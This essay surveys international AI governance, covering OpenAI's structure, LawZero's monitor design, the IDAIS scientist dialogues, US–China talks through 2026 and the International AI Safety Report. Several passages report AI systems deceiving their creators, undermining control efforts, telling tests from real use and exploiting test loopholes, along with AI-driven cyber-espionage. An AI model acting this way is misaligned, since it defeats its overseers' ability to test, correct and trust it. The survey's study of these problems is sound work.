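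Other organisers still prefer the older format. In April 2026 more than a hundred experts, some of them from AI companies, met at Asilomar to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. The conference secretariat itself adopted the resulting principles, according to *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026).

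### OpenAI's promise

Researchers who attend a conference return to employers who may not share their aims. A laboratory founded by well-meaning researchers could, in theory, avoid this problem. Musk, Sutskever, Altman and others announced OpenAI in December 2015, eleven months after the Puerto Rico conference. It was a non-profit, and its founders promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents. Donors pledged $1 billion.

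Competition was part of the idea for OpenAI from the beginning. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later released in a lawsuit, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The founders of DeepMind, which Google owned, and two of the future founders of OpenAI had all attended the Puerto Rico conference, but the two groups were rivals by the end of the year.

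In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of development would become a race without time for safety. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

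OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close enough to building artificial general intelligence. This was a remarkable promise for an AI laboratory, and it addressed the right problem, but OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival met those conditions. In 2021 several senior employees left and founded Anthropic because they wanted to put more weight on safety. Anthropic seemed a good candidate, yet OpenAI has gone on competing with it. He Jiankui's case showed that the rules on gene editing had the same weakness, because they let a researcher judge for himself whether he had met them. OpenAI also stands to lose a great deal of money if it decides that a rival qualifies.

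### Paying for the computers

OpenAI's donors gave much less than they had pledged. The company later said it had received under $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. Training large models was going to cost billions, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the non-profit's board. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer and much more later.

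The cap was a serious attempt to share the benefits of AI. If AI became as valuable as the founders expected, most of the wealth would go to an organisation with a duty to humanity. The promise of openness did not last as well. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and design, citing both competition and safety.

The non-profit's directors dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do so and had no duty to investors. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also owned a stake in the company and expected to sell some of it soon at a high price. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

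Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, later testified that the board had discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic that weekend and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. The merger did not happen, but the discussion was the closest OpenAI is known to have come to what the charter described.

A law firm's review of the episode, which the new board accepted, found that trust had broken down and that the directors hadn't acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. That finding counts against treating the episode as a contest between safety and profit that profit won. The directors also explained themselves very badly. Still, the episode showed that a board can't control a laboratory if the staff are willing to leave and another company owns the computers.

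In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have reduced the non-profit's control. Twelve former employees asked to be heard in a lawsuit Musk had brought against the company, and in their brief they accused it of abandoning its mission. Less than two weeks later Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, joined other critics in an open letter against the plan, as Fortune reported. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control.

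Under the arrangement completed that October, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of a public benefit corporation, a kind of company that must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission. The arrangement removed the cap on profits and gave the foundation about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest.

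Whether the change benefits the public depends on how well OpenAI does. If it does moderately well, the foundation gets about a quarter of the gains, whereas under the old rules investors might have taken nearly everything before reaching their caps. If it does spectacularly well, the foundation gets far less than it would have under the cap, which the founders designed for that outcome.

The critics and the two attorneys general saved the non-profit's formal control, and a foundation with shares then worth about $130 billion can do a lot of good. But under competitive pressure, OpenAI gave up the promises that would have constrained it most, on openness and on freedom from investors. This didn't require bad people, because someone who believes that a safe laboratory has to be at the frontier will find a good reason for each new investor.

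### Bengio's network and LawZero

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Asilomar principles, proposed a different design in 2023. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he asked what would happen if regulation didn't work perfectly and someone used a very powerful AI system to do harm or seize power, or lost control of it. As a "plan B", he wanted several non-profit laboratories in different countries to work together on defending democracy and human rights, and eventually on defences against rogue AI. They would be independent of governments but subject to strong rules with an international and democratic mandate.

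Having several laboratories matters because any one could fail or fall under the control of a company or a government. The American consultants of 1946 wanted to spread nuclear plants among countries for a similar reason. If Bengio's network had existed in 2023, a crisis on one board would have left the other laboratories intact. But each extra laboratory is another place from which someone could steal a dangerous model.

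As non-profits, these laboratories would not answer to shareholders, but they would still have to pay for computers. Donations didn't cover OpenAI's costs even in 2019, and frontier models have become far more expensive since. Governments are the most likely source of that much money, and they would probably want something in return, perhaps military help. The laboratories could also make coexistence harder, because China might see a group of democracies building powerful AI to defend themselves as another competitor, even if the group's purpose was peaceful.

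In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. It is a single laboratory, not yet a network. It avoids part of the funding problem by building a different kind of AI. Most companies are developing agents, which pursue goals by taking actions. LawZero is working on what Bengio calls a "Scientist AI", which would have no goals of its own and would estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Used alongside a company's agent, it could estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high.

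This is close to the monitoring program that Selman described in Puerto Rico. If it works, LawZero won't have to win the race or sell a popular product, so it has less reason than OpenAI had to seek investors. LawZero has not yet had to choose between its mission and an investor's money. However, the monitor must model the world well enough to predict what a very capable agent might do, and training it could cost nearly as much as training the agent. LawZero would also have to persuade companies to install something that sometimes stops their products from working.

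## Meetings of Chinese and Western scientists and former officials on AI

LawZero's monitor would protect people only from systems whose developers install it, and some AI developers are in China. Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have met to agree on limits that would apply to AI in every country. Former officials and experts from China and the United States have met more quietly since 2019. In 2026 the Chinese and US governments set up official talks and agreed on several things that participants in the unofficial meetings had suggested, though there is little direct evidence that the governments got the ideas from those meetings.

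### The call for a Pugwash for AI

In a July 2023 Project Syndicate article, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé called for an AI equivalent of the first Pugwash conference, held in 1957. Slaughter had directed policy planning at the US State Department, and Chehadé had run ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. They wanted leading scientists, technologists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI that could win local, national and global support.

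Pugwash was always narrower than the gathering Slaughter and Chehadé described. Its first 22 participants met to discuss one kind of weapon, and its best-documented success came from a few Americans and Russians arguing about missile defence. The AI meetings since 2023 have been closer to Pugwash than to that gathering. They are small and invitation-only, and their main purpose is to get Chinese and Western experts to agree.

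### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The best known of these meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists convened the first at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Two of the four, Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Yoshua Bengio, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The other two were Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua. CHAI held the meeting with the Ditchley Foundation and FAR AI, a research non-profit.

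Nineteen people signed the resulting statement, four of them from Chinese institutions. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence "in the coming decades". They asked governments to:

- require registration of every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies;
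- monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents;
- have independent auditors check the developers of frontier models;
- define red lines, and make sure that any system that crosses one is shut down immediately, along with all its copies.

They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The organisers released the statement on 31 October, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

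The last request to governments is the hardest to carry out. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can keep a copy, and no government can find every copy. The signatories left governments to work out how to do this together.

The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, now runs the series. According to IDAIS, the forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. That avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but outsiders can't tell from this policy who does fund the forum.

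### The Beijing red lines

The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, and Geoffrey Hinton joined the group. The scientists now listed the red lines that the Ditchley statement had only asked for. They wanted to prohibit the development of AI systems that can:

- copy or improve themselves autonomously;
- seek power;
- deceive their creators;
- help people build weapons of mass destruction;
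- help people conduct cyberattacks.

Their statement cited the Cold War, when cooperation between scientists and governments "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". On the second day they presented the list to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. IDAIS reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this didn't commit them to anything.

Some of the signatories could have acted on the statement as well as endorsing it. They included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Nobody from a leading American AI company signed in Beijing, although Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the next two statements.

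The list describes what a system can do, so developers can test for it before release. But the forbidden abilities are often useful ones. A model that can find security flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* recounts that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed the first documented case of largely autonomous cyber-espionage by AI. Operators with links to China had targeted 30 organisations and broken into several of them. This clearly breached the line on cyberattacks that the scientists had drawn twenty months earlier. Under the Ditchley proposal, governments should have had the model and all its copies shut down, but nobody did this.

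### Safety cases and verification in Venice

In September 2024 the Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, brought the scientists to Venice. There they worked out how governments might enforce the red lines. Their plan, from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), runs roughly as follows:

1. Each country gives an authority the power to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. An international body brings these authorities together to agree on registration, incident reports and a plan for emergencies.
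2. Experts set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability suggesting that a model is getting close to a red line. Models below the thresholds need only limited testing.
3. The developer of a model above the thresholds submits a *safety case*, a quantitative argument that the design is safe, as engineers in other hazardous industries already do. Governments could require independent experts to approve it before the developer trains the model further or releases it.
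4. After release, automatic checks confirm that the assumptions of the safety case still hold, and shut the model down safely if someone uses it in other conditions.
5. Countries recognise each other's safety rules, and could close their markets to anyone who ignores the common standards.

The third step is the most demanding. Testing can reveal dangers but can't rule them out, so the signatories wanted an argument about the design itself. But they also wrote that nobody had yet developed the science needed to control such advanced systems. If they were right, nobody could write a convincing safety case for one, and a government that applied the rule strictly would in effect ban these systems until the science improved. Some of the signatories may have wanted that.

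The group also asked for research on verification, so that one country could check another's claims about safety without learning its secrets. They suggested independent audits, audit trails in software, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Much of what the Venice plan relied on had yet to be developed, whereas the experts who met in Geneva in 1958 already had seismographs. The scientists therefore proposed a series of international funds for the work. They seem to have found it hard to settle on an amount. The version in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets an eventual target of a third of AI research and development, while the other published version asks for "a significant fraction".

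Nathan Gardels, who co-founded the Berggruen Institute and edits its magazine, was writing about his own guests when he compared the dialogues to Pugwash and called the Venice statement the first consensus between leading scientists of East and West on regulating AI as a global public good. This is too generous, because the Ditchley signatories had already called AI safety a global public good eleven months earlier. Gardels also argues that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside can counter the companies' money and the governments' security concerns. Most of the signatories are academics, but those in Venice included staff from Anthropic and Zhipu, which both have a financial interest in AI.

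On the second day, policymakers including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined the scientists to discuss how countries might carry out the plan.

### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth dialogue was about deception. The Safe AI Forum held it in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (where Yao is dean) and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In Beijing sixteen months earlier, the scientists had treated deceptive AI as something to prevent. In Shanghai they presented case studies and wrote that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

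They made three requests. Governments should require developers to test models thoroughly and monitor them before and after release. Countries should agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate the checking. Researchers should look for ways to make systems safe from the beginning, rather than adding safety measures later. The first two requests largely repeat those made in Venice. As in Beijing, the scientists then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

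IDAIS signatories include a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun and Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute of a research academy under China's industry ministry. The organisers planned a fifth dialogue for early 2026, but it isn't clear whether it took place.

### What governments and companies adopted

No government appears to have made the Beijing red lines into law, and nobody has set up the Venice funds. Several other proposals have partial counterparts, but they are hard to attribute to the dialogues.

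Zhipu is the best candidate among companies. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the red lines in March 2024. Two months later, at a government summit in Seoul, Zhipu was the only company from mainland China among the first 16 to promise to define the risks that would make a model too dangerous to release. Zhang may have signed both because he already held these views. Anthropic had published its own thresholds before the scientists met in Beijing, and the Venice statement acknowledges such voluntary policies as something to build on.

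The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a more interesting case. Two of its researchers signed the Venice statement and it helped to host the next dialogue. It has also developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described as similar to his company's. Scott Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, cites these tests as evidence that China now takes such risks more seriously than it did in 2024. The dialogues may have contributed to this change, since they gave Chinese researchers regular contact with people who were already working on the problem. But models were also becoming visibly more dangerous, and researchers in Shanghai could see that for themselves. (A separate conference in Singapore, which produced a list of research priorities in 2025 known as the Singapore Consensus, makes it harder still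 to say which meeting influenced whom.)

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. This is the closest match among governments to the Venice statement's earlier recommendation of incident reporting between national authorities. However, Washington and Moscow have had a crisis hotline since 1963, so officials could have had the idea without the scientists.

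### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

The former officials started meeting before the scientists did and chose a narrower subject. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University have brought together experts on AI in national security. They meet in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. The officials' and scientists' networks share some funding and some people. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who founded the Tsinghua centre, has signed three of the four IDAIS statements.

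By early 2024 the two teams had held nine meetings, in spite of a pandemic and a change of US president. In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the American side lists what they had come to agree on:

- AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, in particular the rules on sparing civilians (*distinction*) and on not causing civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain (*proportionality*).
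- Such weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control.
- Humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it.

These points are general, and the word "appropriate" in the second point can be interpreted in many ways. An American and a Chinese officer could both accept that point and still disagree about whether a drone may choose its own targets.

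The teams knew of this problem, so they started a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions that each government had already published instead of writing joint ones, which would probably have been vague. This work is slow, but it matters because two governments that use the same word differently can sign an agreement and then accuse each other in good faith of breaking it.

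Ryan Hass, who runs Brookings' China centre and has taken part in the talks for seven years, describes their progress as "very jagged" in the Brookings podcast. Some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then one achieves a lot. A funder who judged the talks by a single meeting could easily overrate or underrate them.

### Mundie, Summers and Kissinger

Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, co-chaired the American side of another dialogue. Its second meeting took place by video on 7 August 2024. Wang Chao, president of the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), chaired the Chinese delegation, which included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington. CPIFA works closely with the foreign ministry.

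The participants have access to government ministers. But CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2024) describes their discussion as "candid and in-depth" and gives almost no other detail, so outsiders cannot judge whether the discussion was useful.

Henry Kissinger, who had attended Pugwash in the 1960s, pressed for talks of this kind in the last year of his life. He met Xi Jinping in Beijing in July 2023, at the age of 100. In October he and the political scientist Graham Allison argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Xi and President Biden should discuss the dangers of AI when they met in California the next month. The two presidents endorsed an official dialogue on AI at that meeting, although American officials had their own reasons for wanting one. Kissinger's connection to the Mundie–Summers dialogue is less clear. He was writing a book on AI with Mundie and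 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, when he died that November, but this doesn't show that he started the dialogue.

### What participants do between meetings

Much of the work happens outside the main sessions. In April 2026, three private experts visited Shanghai and Beijing for six days to discuss *loss of control*, the danger that AI systems become too capable and autonomous for people to supervise and correct. They were Steven Kelly, a former White House cybersecurity official; Mark Beall, who had directed AI strategy at a Pentagon office; and Karson Elmgren, a researcher on China.

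Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe in *Ahead of Beijing* how they divided the work. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Elmgren explained technical ways to supervise an AI system, such as using other AI systems to monitor it. Kelly presented indications and warning, a method intelligence agencies use in which analysts decide in advance which events would probably come before an attack and then watch for them. Kelly's institute has adapted this method to look for early signs that people are losing control of an AI system.

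They gave these talks at two public conferences, but had some of their most substantive conversations in hallways, over meals and in private meetings with researchers, officials and people from industry. After returning home, they published a short account of the trip on the eve of the presidents' summit in Beijing. It concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue and recommended it. They plainly hoped that officials would read it, but AI was already on the summit's agenda, so they can't have put it there.

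### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time US and Chinese leaders had agreed on a limit to the military use of AI. People who favour unofficial talks have an interest in crediting those talks for the agreement.

The timing supports them, because the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reached the same position at least six months earlier. The teams had worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to discuss such sensitive questions directly. If each team briefed its own government, each president would have known before Lima that the other side was likely to accept the wording.

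But the Americans didn't learn the principle from these talks. The US government had already committed in 2022 to keeping a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France had made similar commitments. Only China's agreement was new in Lima, so any influence the talks had would have been on Beijing. No document from Beijing has surfaced that is comparable even to Mikhail Millionshchikov's self-interested report on Pugwash. Xi also gave up very little by agreeing to the statement, because few leaders want to let a machine start a nuclear war. The private talks probably made the statement somewhat easier to reach, but it might well have happened without them.

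### Why Geneva failed

The official dialogue that Biden and Xi had endorsed in California took place only once, in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail. According to Scott Singer, China sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls on advanced chips. In the Brookings podcast, Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor preparation, since the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and what they might achieve.

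The episode is also awkward for the private talks, which should at least help each side learn what the other wants to discuss. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been meeting for five years, and just before Geneva they had proposed subjects including cyberattacks on hospitals and dams, the release of dangerous germs, and faked videos of politicians. Either the teams hadn't learned that Beijing would bring up chips, or they had learned it and their governments went ahead anyway. The second seems more likely, given how openly China was complaining about the controls.

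### The summits of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments would resume talks on AI. The agreement had little substance at first. China announced the dialogue without giving a date, and CSIS noted that the United States had still issued no matching statement a week later. Trump's trade representative said they hadn't discussed controls on chip exports. Hass thought the announcement still mattered, because the two leaders knew they would meet again in September and had created an expectation of progress by then.

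The talks planned before that second meeting took place in New York on 20 September, between the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), was much more reserved. It mentioned AI in one sentence at the end, reporting only that the teams had discussed it.

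When the Washington summit ended, it seemed to have produced no formal agreement on AI, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote as much that day. Late the same night the White House published a list of results that included two on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, describes a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next session due by November, and a direct channel between the governments for incidents. ("Super intelligence" is simply the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

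China confirmed both the next day, and the two governments' texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) use nearly the same words. However, the White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese government's text calls it AI throughout. The governments were still using different names for it more than two years after the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had begun comparing definitions.

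More seriously, Berkowitz points out that neither government has explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what it would tell the other. If an American company's model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, a prompt warning might prevent a crisis, but giving it would also mean admitting fault and revealing what the model can do. Officials will be tempted to wait unless they have settled beforehand what they must report. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) nevertheless thought the summit's modest steps were important, because working groups could stop later disputes from escalating.

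By November the plans were more specific. Bessent said in a speech that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Singer had recommended something similar in May. He wanted the governments to compare how they organise *red teams*, groups of testers who try to make a model misbehave, without sharing the specific prompts that extract dangerous information.

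Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. If so, the agreement goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Its scope is unclear because Bessent described it in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The first wording would restrict a drone that picks its own targets, but the second probably wouldn't. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had left the same question open by using the word "appropriate".

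The leaders still disagreed about wider rules. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue held the session due that month. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

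### The sceptics and the case for deniability

Sceptics of the unofficial meetings first point to the participants' lack of authority. Nobody at Ditchley Park or Munich could bind a government, and only a few could bind a company. The scientists in Venice asked for an international body with the power to close markets, but they had no authority to create one. Edelman, who has worked both inside and outside government, concedes in the Brookings podcast that people like him "are not the government".

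The critics also doubt that Chinese participants speak for themselves. Some have indeed held high office, some work for state institutions, and Beijing would be unlikely to let them meet foreigners regularly if it objected to what they said. This is a reason to avoid the talks only if one mistakes them for free academic debate. A Chinese participant who repeats the official position at least shows the Americans what it is, and one who reports back to the government passes on what the Americans said, as participants did at Pugwash. The American participants include former officials too. Former US officials told the South China Morning Post that the renewed official talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The Chinese side presumably hopes to learn the same about America.

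A third worry is that China will use talks about safety to get chips. Geneva gave some grounds for this, and Singer, who favours dialogue, wants Washington to reject any exchange of chips for promises about safety. He is right to be wary, because delivered chips are hard to take back and a promise to test models carefully is hard to check and easy to drop. So far in 2026 the two subjects have stayed fairly separate. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, and Bessent still came home with an agreement on military AI. China may also want American chips less than before. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips they are allowed to buy, as China tries to build its own. But analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the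 new restrictions to test how long the improvement in relations can last.

Edelman responds to the complaint about authority by arguing that the talks are useful because the participants have none. Private experts can look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap, and governments have "total deniability in the outcomes". An official who suggests a limit on military AI has made an offer, which the other side can reject, publicise or treat as a sign of weakness. If a retired official suggests the same limit over dinner, a government can ignore it or later present it as its own idea. Edelman saw the same freedom in a UN group of experts on cybersecurity, whose conclusions governments could adopt in part or not at all.

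This is a good defence of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, but it also makes them nearly impossible to evaluate, because nobody mentions the dinner whether or not the method works. If it does work, the government takes the credit.

The defence applies less well to IDAIS, because the scientists sign and publish their statements. Beijing can disown a remark made in private more easily than a statement signed in Shanghai by the director of an institute under its own industry ministry. That may be why the statements cover only what AI should never do, and not what either country would give up to prevent it.

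## Scientific panels on AI appointed by governments and the United Nations

The scientists who signed the Beijing and Venice statements told governments what to forbid. Governments have meanwhile appointed their own panels to summarise the evidence on AI without making recommendations. The obvious model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), though the designers of the AI panels have mostly tried to avoid its slowness.

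### How the climate panel gets governments to agree

Governments agree on an outline for each IPCC report, and scientists then draft the chapters on their own. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts before governments endorse the report. About 650 people attended the first joint meeting of lead authors for the current round of reports, in December 2025.

The IPCC (2024) has three levels of endorsement. Governments *accept* a full report as comprehensive, objective and balanced, without debating its wording. They *adopt* the synthesis report section by section. They *approve* the Summary for Policymakers, a short digest of each report, line by line. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, draws on observations of IPCC sessions between 2014 and 2022 to describe how a sentence gets through:

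1. The chair opens the sentence for discussion. If no delegation objects, it stands.
2. If someone objects, the authors answer from a podium and may suggest other wording, which has to be consistent with the underlying chapters.
3. If a few delegations are still unhappy, they join the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. If there are many, the chair sends the sentence to a separate meeting, which one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country run together.
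4. The new wording goes back to the full session, where silence counts as consent. If no wording satisfies everybody, the governments delete the sentence or record the disagreement.

Approving a summary usually takes a week. The authors also have some power, because the IPCC would face severe criticism if governments changed a statement without the authors' consent. When governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis report, the authors threatened to resign. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalled that this made the delegates "suddenly more cooperative".

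This laborious process leads governments to treat the findings as their own, and they are not supposed to dispute them later in climate negotiations. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* notes that people credit the 2013–14 reports with informing the Paris Agreement's temperature goal.

But approval also weakens the text. In 2014 several governments objected to a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income, because it was relevant to the negotiations for the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained afterwards that the "summary for policymakers" had become a summary by policymakers. Approval doesn't always commit governments to the findings, either. In 2018 the United States approved a summary on 1.5°C of warming, then had the minutes record that this didn't mean it endorsed all the findings.

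The process is also slow. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments must agree on the timetable, and Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026) reports that by March 2026 they had failed at five meetings in a row to decide when to publish the next reports. Many governments wanted the reports in 2028, in time for a worldwide review of climate policy. Others, including China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia, wanted a later date, arguing that developing countries needed more time to read and approve them. At the fifth meeting, in Bangkok, delegates also failed to approve the minutes of three earlier meetings.

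### Bletchley and the chair's report

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The governments attending declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI" and agreed to support a report on the science. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report.

The rules set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gave the chair, Yoshua Bengio, the final say over the report's scope, writers and wording, powers that governments have at the IPCC. Each country at the summit could nominate an expert to an advisory panel, which would meet at least twice and comment on drafts. If the advisers disagreed, the chair would try to reach consensus and then decide. An adviser who still objected could have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

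As a result, the report was produced quickly. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before another summit, in Seoul, Paris and Delhi respectively. A yearly report still proved too slow, so the team issued two shorter updates between the full editions, one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November.

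The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 contributors and covered general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of task. The contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), narrowed the subject to risks that arise in the most capable systems. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because the UN was setting up a panel with a wider remit.

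Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release. They also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may mean the harm comes first.

The disadvantage of the chair's freedom is that no government has to agree with anything in the report, which carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A minister whose country nominated an adviser to Bengio can ignore the report without inconsistency, but one who approved a sentence at the IPCC will find it embarrassing to deny it later.

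Readers must also place a lot of trust in one person, and Bengio has strong public views on the subject. He signed the Ditchley statement and founded a laboratory to build safer AI. The reviewers are a partial safeguard, because they included companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which had good reason to object to exaggerated dangers.

### The United States steps back

The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* announced that the first advisory panel had members from both the United States and China. By 2026 the United States was no longer among the countries nominating advisers, whose number had fallen from 30 to 29. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts of the report but declined to back the final version.

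They gave no public reason. They may have disliked the content, but the Trump administration was also leaving many kinds of international bodies. Its withdrawal from the IPCC had put that panel's budget under pressure, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026).

This had little practical effect on the writing, because American academics and companies still took part. But the two countries that matter most for frontier AI were each only partly involved. China's government nominated an adviser and America's didn't, while most of the leading American developers reviewed drafts and no Chinese developers did.

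### What rivals can share

Singapore has done better at bringing both sets of companies together. In April 2025 it convened more than 100 experts from 11 countries to agree on which technical problems in AI safety most need research. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by officials from Singapore's technology regulator, describes the resulting Singapore Consensus as a shared research agenda with three parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them once they are in use.

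A second meeting in May 2026 drew people from 13 countries, and its results appeared in July as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). The contributors, who took part as individuals, worked for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They added a fourth part on how society can withstand accidents and misuse, because prevention was failing in some areas. They also wrote a companion report on managing AI agents.

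Casper and Mindermann argue that competitors have reason to help each other with research in "areas of mutual interest", where a developer loses little by sharing and everyone gains. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but exchange safety information because a crash makes passengers nervous about both. They argue that a serious AI accident anywhere could frighten the public everywhere, and that a criminal in one country can use a model from another.

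The argument depends on separating knowledge that makes a model safer from knowledge that makes it more capable. For some items on the list this is fairly easy:

- A filter that removes weapons-related text from training data doesn't help anyone build a stronger model.
- Agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk tell a rival what a company fears, but not how it trains its models.
- Common formats for reporting incidents reveal failures, which is embarrassing but gives away few methods.
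- Checks built into AI chips, which the Venice statement also proposed, are meant to keep a developer's secrets safe.

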